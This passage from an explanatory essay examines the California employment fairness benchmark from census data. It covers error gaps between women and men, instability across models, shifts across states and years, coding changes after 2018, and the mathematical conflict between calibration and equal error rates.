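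| Model | Women, ordinary | Men, ordinary | Gap | Women, ensemble | Men, ensemble | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 25.8% | 20.8% | 5.0 points | 25.5% | 20.6% | 4.9 points |
| Decision tree | 24.8% | 20.0% | 4.8 points | 17.8% | 12.0% | 5.8 points |
| Random forest | 24.0% | 19.2% | 4.8 points | 17.5% | 12.1% | 5.4 points |

Resampling hardly changed logistic regression, as expected for a model with few parameters fitted to hundreds of thousands of records. Decision trees were much less stable, and the ensemble of trees withheld predictions for 22.5 percent of women and 22.3 percent of men. Assuming it made a prediction for every child and children are as common in California as in the national file, it withheld predictions for about 27 percent of adults.

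Withholding predictions lowered the trees' error rates by removing the hardest cases. The figures for women imply that ordinary decision trees were wrong about nearly half of the excluded women, which is barely better than chance. An agency using such a system would still have to make decisions about the people excluded, and the lower error rates don't measure how good those decisions would be.

### Is employment close to fair?

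Across their datasets, Cooper and colleagues concluded that most common fairness benchmarks are close to fair once researchers account for this disagreement, even without a fairness intervention. By "fair" they mean that groups have similar error rates. They argue that researchers who study only a few models can mistake random variation for unfairness and then credit a new method with removing it.

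Their clearest example is COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 people that researchers use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. Among 1,010 random forests, one had an error rate 9 points higher for non-White people than for White people, while another had an error rate 7 points higher for White people. Averaged over all the forests, the gap was only one point. A researcher who trained a single forest could have reported bias against either group.

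Some of that range probably comes from which people ended up in the test set rather than from unstable training. The forests came from ten train/test splits, and the three forests with the largest gaps against White people all came from the same split. With only a few hundred White people in a test set, a split can make every forest look unfair to them. More bootstrapping would not fix this, because every model in a split is tested on the same people.

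The California employment task is one of the exceptions to the general conclusion. The gap between men and women stayed near five points for every type of model and did not shrink when trees became more stable. It grew in relative terms, since an ordinary random forest was wrong about women 1.25 times as often as about men, while the ensemble was wrong about them 1.45 times as often.

Sampling error cannot explain this gap either. A 20 percent test set holds about 38,000 women and 37,000 men, which gives the gap a margin of error of about 0.6 points. The plus-or-minus figures beside the gaps in Cooper and colleagues' detailed tables are less helpful. Each is the difference between the two groups' standard deviations, so it is zero whenever the two groups' errors vary equally, however much they vary.

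Predictions on California employment were also about as stable for women as for men. Cooper and colleagues compared the distributions of self-consistency for the two sexes by measuring the area between their cumulative curves. For random forests, this area was 0.004 on California employment and 0.127 on UCI Adult, where predictions for men were clearly less stable.

The tables also make it possible to check equalized odds, after a small conversion. Cooper and colleagues list false positives and false negatives as shares of the whole group, although their text defines the rates in the usual way. Among women, logistic regression had false positives of 20.1 percent and false negatives of 5.7 percent, which add up to the total error of 25.8. The base rate follows from

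base rate = share predicted employed − false positives + false negatives.

For women this is 56.6 − 20.1 + 5.7 = 42.2 percent, and for men it is 52.3 − 12.0 + 8.8 = 49.1 percent. Dividing the false positives by the share without a job and the false negatives by the share with one gives the usual rates:

| Model | False positive rate, women and men | True positive rate, women and men |
|---|---|---|
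| Logistic regression | 34.8%, 23.6% | 86.5%, 82.1% |
| Random forest | 26.8%, 18.7% | 79.9%, 80.2% |

The false positive gap for logistic regression is 11 points, compared with 8 in the original table. The random forest nearly satisfies equal opportunity but is still far from equalized odds.

The gap may arise because the features do not include sex. The random forest predicted that 49 percent of both women and men were employed, although the true shares differed by seven points. Without sex as a feature, a model cannot easily account for women being less likely to be employed than men of the same age, education and marital status. Adding sex might shrink the gap, and comparing the two versions on the same splits would be an easy test.

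By contrast, error rates by race were nearly equal. Logistic regression had an error of 23.3 percent for non-White people and 23.4 percent for White people, and the gap stayed below one percentage point for every model and ensemble. But "non-White" combines Asian, Black and Native people with people of other or several races, so high error rates in some of these groups can offset low ones in others. The White and non-White error rates would probably be close in a new sample too, but this doesn't show that the 36 leaves have similar errors.

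The general conclusion also depends on the measure. On California incomes, logistic regression predicted a high income for 43.3 percent of White people and 34.1 percent of non-White people, and the ensemble had the same 9.2-point gap. Averaging many models removes differences that arise by chance, but not those that every model learns from the data. Ding and colleagues similarly found that larger datasets did not necessarily reduce disparities.

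### Moving a model to another state

Ding and colleagues trained models on one state's data and tested them on another's. They describe the results as generally unpredictable, since accuracy and fairness could each get better or worse. They present this finding for their census data as a whole, so we can't tell from it how much either would change for a model trained on California employment.

A model's error can change in a new state because the mix of people differs or because similar people have different chances of being employed. A researcher can separate these two causes by applying the home state's errors to the new state's population. In the next example, the California shares come from Deng and Hsu's counts, and the other figures are invented.

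| Age band | Error in California | Share in California | Share in the new state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 12% | 44% | 38% |
| 35 to 59 | 24% | 33% | 32% |
| 60 or over | 16% | 23% | 30% |

The model's overall error in California is 16.9 percent. If its error in each age band stayed the same, the new state's different age mix would raise the overall error to 17.0 percent. If the measured error there were 20 percent, age mix would account for only about 0.2 points of the rise, and most of the rest would have to come from higher errors within the bands. The same calculation with all 36 leaves would also account for differences in race and sex, though many leaves would be nearly empty in smaller states.

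Small test samples can also make transfers look more unpredictable than they are. If a model had the same true error of 20 percent for Black people in all 50 states, and each state's test set included 300 Black people, the measured errors would still differ by about ten percentage points between the lowest and highest states, and a map of them would seem to show large regional differences.

When a model is tested in a state it was not trained on, all of that state's records can serve as test data. A model trained in California could be tested on all 735 Native people in Deng and Hsu's New York data, with a margin of error of 2.9 points for the group as a whole. A 20 percent test set from the same data would include only about 147 of them, with a margin of error of 6.5 points.

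Fairness interventions also had different effects in different states. Ding and colleagues argue that researchers need to specify where an intervention applies, for example to one national model or to a separate model for each state. Consider a country of two states with equal numbers of employed people from groups A and B. In the first state, the true positive rate is 90 percent for A and 80 percent for B, and in the second the rates are reversed. Both groups have a combined rate of 85 percent, so a method that enforces equal opportunity nationally has nothing to correct, although each state has a gap of ten percentage points. Results from California alone can't support a national claim, which needs national data or the same test repeated in many states.

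### Changes between 2014 and 2018

Ding and colleagues found more stability over time. Fairness measures changed less from year to year than accuracy did, with or without a fairness intervention, a result they call somewhat surprising.

A model's accuracy can fall while its fairness gap stays about the same if most changes affect both groups similarly. The gap is the difference between two groups' rates, so raising or lowering both rates equally doesn't change it. For example, if an ageing model's error rises from 20 to 22 percent for one group and from 25 to 27 percent for another, its accuracy drops by two points but the gap is still five points.

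Stability was also more likely in this period because the US economy grew every year and unemployment fell steadily. If one group lost far more jobs than another in a recession, the changes would not cancel, and a model trained on earlier data would start to overpredict employment for the group that lost more. These five years include no recession, so they are weak evidence about what would happen in one.

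For small groups, the annual files provide little evidence of whether error rates change or stay the same. The margin of error for a change between two years is √2 times the margin for one year. Assuming again 20 percent test sets and an error of 20 percent, that is 10 percentage points for an average Native leaf and 1.3 for an average White leaf. A rise in a Native leaf's error from 18 to 26 percent would therefore not be good evidence of a real change.

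Gaps can be stable from year to year and still be large. Ding and colleagues report that disparities did not reliably shrink over the years. A gap that persists in every annual file is unlikely to be an accident of one sample, so it is a better reason to change a model than a gap that appears once.

### What breaks in files after 2018?

The standard task stops working in the 2019 file because the Census Bureau replaced one of its sixteen features. The variable for a person's place in the household, RELP, became RELSHIPP, with new codes:

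| Person | RELP, to 2018 | RELSHIPP, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference person | 0 | 20 |
| Husband or wife | 1 | 21 (opposite sex) or 23 (same sex) |
| Unmarried partner | 13 | 22 (opposite sex) or 24 (same sex) |
| Roomer or boarder | 11 | No separate code |
| Resident of an institution | 16 | 37 |
| Resident of a dormitory or similar place | 17 | 38 |

The task definition requires a column called RELP, so the code fails visibly when that column is missing. If a user renames the new column to RELP, the code runs but the model's predictions become unreliable. If a logistic regression trained on 2018 data has a weight of −0.1 on the raw code, changing the reference person's code from 0 to 20 lowers z by 2, which reduces a 60 percent predicted chance of being employed to 17 percent. A decision tree that separated institutions from dormitories by splitting above code 16 would put everyone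 in the new file on the dormitory side, because all the new codes are 20 or higher.

The safe approach is to convert both versions of the relationship variable to a shared set of categories, with one code for spouses and one for unmarried partners. The match is still imperfect because the newer form offers different answers, and some people who once counted as roomers must now choose another one.

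The 2020 file has a more serious problem because the pandemic interrupted the survey's mailings and home visits, and fewer households responded than usual. Those that responded tended to be better educated and better off. The Census Bureau judged that the results did not meet its normal standards and released the one-year file as an experimental product, with special weights to reduce the bias.

The standard folktables workflow discards those weights. Suppose 70 percent of graduates and 45 percent of other people have jobs. If graduates make up 35 percent of the population but 42 percent of the respondents, the employment rate is 53.8 percent in the population and 55.5 percent in the unweighted file. This bias could also differ between racial groups, which would create or hide a gap in base rates.

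The label may also have behaved differently in 2020, because it is 0 for people who have a job but are absent from it, such as a waiter whose restaurant had closed temporarily. Such absences are rare in ordinary years, but lockdowns probably made them much more common in jobs that people could not do from home. A model trained on 2018 data would tend to predict that these people were employed, so its false positive rate would rise most in the groups that held such jobs.

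The 2019 file can help separate some of these effects because it has the new relationship codes but was collected in an ordinary year. A researcher could train one model on 2018 data with the relationship feature and another without it, then test both on the 2019 and later files. If only the model with the feature got worse in 2019, the new codes would be the likely cause. If neither model got worse until 2020, the more likely causes would be the pandemic's effect on jobs, the drop in responses and the changes to race coding that began that year.

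## Can the task show whether a classifier is fair?

The task can show how a classifier's mistakes differ between groups of Californians, but it can't show on its own whether those differences are fair. Fairness depends on what happens to people because of a prediction, and no employer or agency uses these predictions to make decisions about the survey's respondents.

### A prediction without a decision

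A false positive in this task is a jobless person whom the classifier labels employed, and whether the error harms that person depends on how someone uses the prediction. The logistic regression that Cooper and colleagues trained on the California data had a false positive rate of 34.8 percent for women and 23.6 percent for men. If an agency used the model to offer a training course to everyone labeled not employed, more than a third of jobless women would miss out, compared with less than a quarter of jobless men. If a lender used it to offer a small loan to everyone labeled employed, it would offer loans to a larger share of jobless women than of jobless men. A loan could help a jobless person or, if they couldn't repay it, harm them.

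The right fairness criterion also depends on the use. Equal opportunity compares error rates only among people who have jobs. That could suit the lender, but the agency offers its course to people without jobs, so it would care about equal false positive rates. A paper that reports only equal opportunity on this task implicitly treats "employed" as the prediction people want.

Ding and colleagues want researchers to use the tasks to compare methods, to see how fairness criteria relate to one another and to test whether a method that works in one place works in another. They did not design the tasks to answer questions about real decisions. They note that social scientists use census data to study inequality in work, income and housing, but say their own contribution is not in this direction. In their documentation, they say that research on inequality should not rely purely on these datasets.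 They also warn that a test on data with few members of a group can create an "illusion of 'checking a box'" for fairness.

### How does hiring differ?

The word "employment" makes it easy to read results on the task as results about hiring. Screening job applicants is a different problem in almost every respect:

| | California employment task | Screening job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| People | A sample of residents, including retired people and often children | People who applied for a particular job |
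| Features | Age, disability, marital status and other survey answers | Work history, qualifications, test results |
| Label | Whether the person worked last week | How well the person would do the job |
| Who has a label | Everyone in the file | Only the applicants whom the employer hired |
| Positive predictions | No limit | Limited by the number of vacancies |
| Result of a prediction | None | An interview or a rejection |

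The difference in labels matters most, because whether someone has a job depends partly on earlier hiring decisions. Suppose 100 equally capable people in each of two groups want work, and prejudiced employers hire 80 from one group and 60 from the other. A classifier that predicted these outcomes without error would satisfy equalized odds, but an employer who used it to choose between applicants would repeat the prejudice.

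*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* describes this as a gap between what researchers want to measure and what they observe. If the gap is larger for some groups than for others, an algorithm's true fairness can differ greatly from its measured fairness.

### The same problem in criminal justice

Ding and colleagues compare their distinction to a debate about COMPAS, the dataset on reoffending. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), argue that such data make a poor general benchmark for fairness. One reason is that the label records new arrests, while courts care about new crimes. The difference between the two varies with race because police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. Labels for missed court dates have a similar flaw. Courts worry about defendants who flee, but many people miss a hearing because of work or lack of transport.

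Another reason is that judges decide whom to detain and can ignore a risk score. Some studies suggest that they depart from scores more often for Black defendants than for White ones, so making the scores fairer would not necessarily make detention fairer.

Bao and colleagues also found that some experiments ignored the criminal justice setting entirely. One of them had repeatedly reviewed papers that treated "high risk" as the outcome a defendant would want, because the dataset codes it as positive. They advise researchers not to use criminal justice data for "horse-race" comparisons of new methods and suggest that reviewers ask for well-designed simulations instead.

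Some of these criticisms apply less to the employment task. Its label comes mostly from people's own answers, and its sample covers the whole population rather than people the police arrested. A misread result is also less likely to influence a debate about sentencing. But the mistake about positive labels applies just as much here, because the task codes "employed" as 1 whether or not anyone would benefit from that prediction.

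### Why can't scores be calibrated and have equal error rates?

Defining a decision would not remove every conflict, because some reasonable standards are mathematically incompatible. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions, which for employment would be:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, every score matches the actual employment rate of the people who receive it.
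- Balance for the positive class: employed people have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people without jobs have the same average score in each group.

The two balance conditions apply the idea of equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates to scores. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that both balance conditions and calibration within groups can hold together only if the groups have the same base rate or prediction is perfect.

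In an invented example of the conflict, the scores are calibrated in both groups, and the classifier labels people with a score above 50 percent as employed.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 80% | 200, of whom 160 are employed | 100, of whom 80 are employed |
| People with a score of 20% | 100, of whom 20 are employed | 200, of whom 40 are employed |
| Base rate | 60% | 40% |
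| Average score of employed people | 73.3% | 60.0% |
| Average score of people without jobs | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| True positive rate | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| False positive rate | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| Group error | 20% | 20% |

A given score corresponds to the same probability of employment in both groups, and the classifier has the same error rate in each. Yet its true positive rate and false positive rate are both 22 points higher in group 1, because more people in that group have the high score.

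The general proof is short. Let b be a group's base rate, u the average score of its members without jobs and v the average score of its employed members. The average score of the whole group is (1 − b)u + bv. Calibration makes this equal to b, which gives

u = (1 − v) × b / (1 − b).

The balance conditions require u and v to be the same in both groups. If one group has a higher base rate, its b / (1 − b) is larger, so the equation can hold in both groups only when 1 − v is zero. Then v is 1 and u is 0, which means prediction is perfect.

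The size of the conflict depends on which groups are compared. Based on Cooper and colleagues' figures, the base rates are 42.2 percent for women and 49.1 percent for men. If employed women and employed men both had an average score of 75 percent, calibration would require an average score of 18 percent for jobless women and 24 percent for jobless men.

Age bands create a much bigger conflict. Roughly 40 percent of people under 35 and 78 percent of people aged 35 to 59 worked during the year. With those figures as base rates, if a calibrated classifier gave employed people in both bands an average score of 85 percent, it would have to give people without jobs an average of 10 percent in the younger band and 53 percent in the older one.

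Forcing the error rates to match makes the label "employed" correct more often for one group than for the other. Suppose that 60 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second are employed, and that the classifier has a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 20 percent for both. Of the people labelled employed, 86 percent in the first group and 73 percent in the second actually have jobs, so someone who acted on the label would have a reason to trust it less for the second group.

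More data will not solve this unless it makes prediction nearly perfect, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that meeting all three conditions even approximately requires either nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Ding and colleagues contrast their tasks with face recognition, where IBM reported a tenfold drop in error for darker-skinned women after it collected more diverse images. Unlike a photograph, a census record usually doesn't contain enough information to get the answer right. When boosted trees predicted income, the gap in true positive rates between White and Black people grew from 11.5 points in the 1994 data (58.0 and 46.5 percent) to 14.8 points in the much larger 2018 data (66.5 and 51.7 percent).

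### When does a gap point to a problem with the classifier?

A gap between groups can come from a bad classifier or from differences in the population that even the best classifier would reflect. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, use causal graphs to separate these possibilities. A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Theirs connect a person's features, label and group, and each graph encodes a different assumption about why groups differ. There are four basic cases:

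| Case | What differs between groups | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of features | The chance of employment for people with the same features |
| Outcome shift | The chance of employment for people with the same features | The mix of features |
| Label shift | The base rate | The features typical of employed people, and those typical of people without jobs |
| Presentation shift | The features typical of people with a given label | The base rate |

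Under covariate and outcome shift, the features influence the label, as education influences employment, while under label and presentation shift, the label influences the features, as a disease causes symptoms. The employment task probably mixes the two directions, since a new job can also cause someone to move house. Even the best possible model is not guaranteed to perform equally well across groups in any of these cases.

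Covariate shift is the easiest case to follow in full. Suppose that age is the only feature and that people of the same age have the same chance of a job in both groups:

| Age | Chance of a job | Best prediction | Error | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60% | Employed | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| 45 | 90% | Employed | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| 75 | 10% | Not employed | 10% | 20% | 20% |

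The best possible classifier is wrong about 16 percent of group A and 28 percent of group B. Its false positive rates are 44 percent for group A and 59 percent for group B. It makes the same prediction for everyone of the same age, and adding group membership as an input would not make it more accurate. The 12-point gap in error arises because group B has more 25-year-olds, whose employment is hard to predict.

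Pfohl and colleagues propose a check called controlled evaluation. They weight each person in the whole population in proportion to the chance that someone with that person's features belongs to the group of interest. The weighted population has the same mix of features as the group. They then subtract the classifier's error on the weighted population from its error on the group.

If groups A and B have 100 people each, B contains three-quarters of the 25-year-olds, a quarter of the 45-year-olds and half of the 75-year-olds. Weighting the population by those fractions gives an error of 28 percent, the same as group B's, so age explains the whole gap.

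Lowering the chance of a job to 70 percent for 45-year-olds in group B adds outcome shift. The group's error rises to 32 percent, while the weighted population's error rises only to 29 percent. This three-point difference means that age doesn't explain the whole gap, but not that a better classifier could close it. Using group membership would make the scores of 45-year-olds more accurate, changing them from 85 percent for everyone to 90 percent in group A and 70 percent in group B. But the classifier would still label all of them as employed, so it would make the same mistakes.

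The check can also miss a bad classifier, as Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. If a model wrongly labelled all 25-year-olds as not employed, its error in the original example would be 20 percent for group A and 40 percent for group B. The weighted population's error would also be 40 percent, so age would appear to explain the entire gap. But a better model would reduce group B's error to 28 percent. This matters for the employment task because the usual logistic regression fits age poorly.

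Features can explain a gap without justifying it. If one group has fewer graduates because its schools are worse, controlling for education accounts for the difference in error but doesn't show whether a decision based on education would be fair.

### What did the census experiment find?

Pfohl and colleagues first tested their predictions on simulated data, where they knew the causes, and the results generally agreed with the theory. They then trained boosted trees on California's 2014–2018 census file, using the income and public health insurance tasks but not the employment task. They also treated Hispanic people as a separate group, a category the standard race codes lack.

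Base rates for income ranged from 20.0 percent for Hispanic people to 50.4 percent for White people, and those for health insurance ranged from 28.6 percent for Asian people to 50.7 percent for Black people. For health insurance, adding race and ethnicity to the features improved predictions for nearly every group, and the other features generally did not explain the gaps in performance. For income, adding race and ethnicity helped less, and the other features explained more of the gaps. These results differ even though both tasks use the same survey and state, which is a good reason not to assume that either result holds for employment.

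Cooper and colleagues found a five-point gap in error between women and men on the employment task, with models that did not use sex as an input. A controlled evaluation could test whether the recorded features explain that gap.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend using controlled evaluation alongside the usual comparison of groups, and using knowledge of how the data arose to choose what to control for. When the causes are unknown, as they are for the census tasks, controlled evaluation can still test whether a group's label depends on more than the recorded features.

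A biased sample can make both kinds of comparison misleading. In one simulation, the sample included 80 percent of people with a negative label in both groups, but 50 percent of those with a positive label in the first group and 25 percent in the second. If half the people in each group had a positive label, the share of positive labels in the sample would be 38 percent for the first group and 24 percent for the second. A model could fit that sample perfectly and still be badly wrong about the population, and no test on the sample alone would reveal the error.

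### Three standards, two classifiers

Researchers who agree on the data can still disagree about which classifier is fairer. Suppose half of the people in each of two groups have jobs, and two classifiers, P and Q, give these results. The best achievable error for each group is the lowest error that any model of a given class can achieve on that group.

| | Best achievable | Classifier P | Classifier Q |
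|---|---|---|---|
| Error in group A | 10% | 25% | 11% |
| Error in group B | 23% | 25% | 26% |
| True positive rates, A and B | | 75%, 75% | 89%, 74% |
| False positive rates, A and B | | 25%, 25% | 11%, 26% |
| Largest gap in rates | | 0 points | 15 points |
| Worst group's error | | 25% | 26% |
| Largest excess over the best achievable error | | 15 points | 3 points |

A researcher who wants equal rates would choose P, because it satisfies equalized odds exactly. A researcher who wants the lowest worst-group error would also choose P, whose worst-group error is one point lower than Q's. Q is better by the standard of multi-group learning, because its error is within three points of the best achievable in both groups, while P's error in group A is 15 points above the best achievable.

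Equal rates and the worst-group standard can also rank classifiers differently. If Q's error in group B fell to 24 percent, Q would have the lower worst-group error, but P would still have the more equal rates. *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* draws the same distinction between minimax fairness, which minimises the highest group loss, and parity in losses.

With 1,000 people in each group, P makes 500 mistakes and Q makes 370. P makes ten fewer mistakes than Q in group B but 140 more in group A. Choosing P would be hard to defend if each mistake denied someone a training course. It would be easier to defend if the groups competed for the same places and unequal error rates gave one group an advantage.

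The best achievable error is itself an imperfect standard, because it depends on the features and the class of models. Group B's 23 percent might come from a survey that asks too little about what affects its members' work, or from a model that fits them poorly. A classifier could then meet the standard while serving group B badly. Researchers must also estimate this error, which is difficult for small groups.

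On California employment, Deng and Hsu test whether a method reduces each group's error, while Cruz and Hardt measure how much accuracy a method loses when it equalises rates. So a method could do well in one study and badly in the other without contradiction. Le Quy and colleagues count more than 20 fairness measures in computer science alone and say that none is universally suitable.

### The case for the benchmark

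The task can still be used to compare methods. Anyone can download the data and repeat an experiment, whereas access to criminal justice records often takes months of applications. The Census Bureau documents every question and code, so critics can find problems such as the missing age filter and measure their effects. The dataset is large enough for researchers to detect small differences between classifiers, at least in the bigger groups. They can also vary the state, year, features or division into groups one at a time.

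In the simulations that Bao and colleagues prefer, the designers know each person's true chance of having a job, so they can calculate the best achievable error exactly. But the designers have to invent the relationships between age, education, disability and race, which real census data already contain. Researchers who use both, as Pfohl and colleagues did, can check a method on simulated data, where they know the true chances, and then see whether it behaves similarly on real records.

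*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) offers a philosophical defence of benchmarks. It treats a benchmark as a measuring instrument, like an intelligence test, whose scores support a conclusion only with further assumptions. Researchers can infer a model's error on new people from the same population if the test data are a large enough random sample and are independent of the model. Broader conclusions require more assumptions. Researchers should define the conclusion, state the conditions it requires, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence.

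For example, the employment task can support the claim that a method reduces gaps between groups on tables of personal data in general only if the task resembles other such datasets. Recent evidence on this is mixed. Simson and colleagues compared seven fairness methods on 44 datasets, including one with 3.2 million records, the size of the national employment task. They combined the datasets with different sensitive attributes to make 136 scenarios and trained 5,440 models. No method was consistently best. Learning fair representations tended to rank well, although it had performed poorly in Ding and colleagues' national income experiment. In many scenarios, a method changed the scores by 0.01 or less compared with ordinary logistic regression.

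How well the other features predicted the sensitive attribute was important to the effect of all seven methods, while differences in base rates mattered for some and hardly at all for others. Simson and colleagues therefore selected small collections of datasets on which the methods behave as differently as possible, including one with five scenarios and one with 22. Testing on such a collection would support a general claim better than testing on employment in more states. However, their study reduced each sensitive attribute to two groups, so it can't show how the methods rank on the 36 leaf groups.

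*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* reports fairness improvements that were not limited to census data. After the 120 census tasks, it tests its method on 12 tasks from other sources. On these, one version improved the fairness measures by 39 to 50 percent over a strong ordinary foundation model but lost 5.2 percent in accuracy.

Testing a method on more datasets supports a more general claim about it, but doesn't supply the decision that the employment task lacks. Simson and colleagues warn that their own collection of datasets could encourage a benchmarking culture with a superficial, purely numerical idea of fairness. Le Quy and colleagues called in 2021 for more open benchmark data from other fields, including recruitment. Real hiring data would involve an actual decision and identifiable harms, but would show job performance only for the applicants who were hired.
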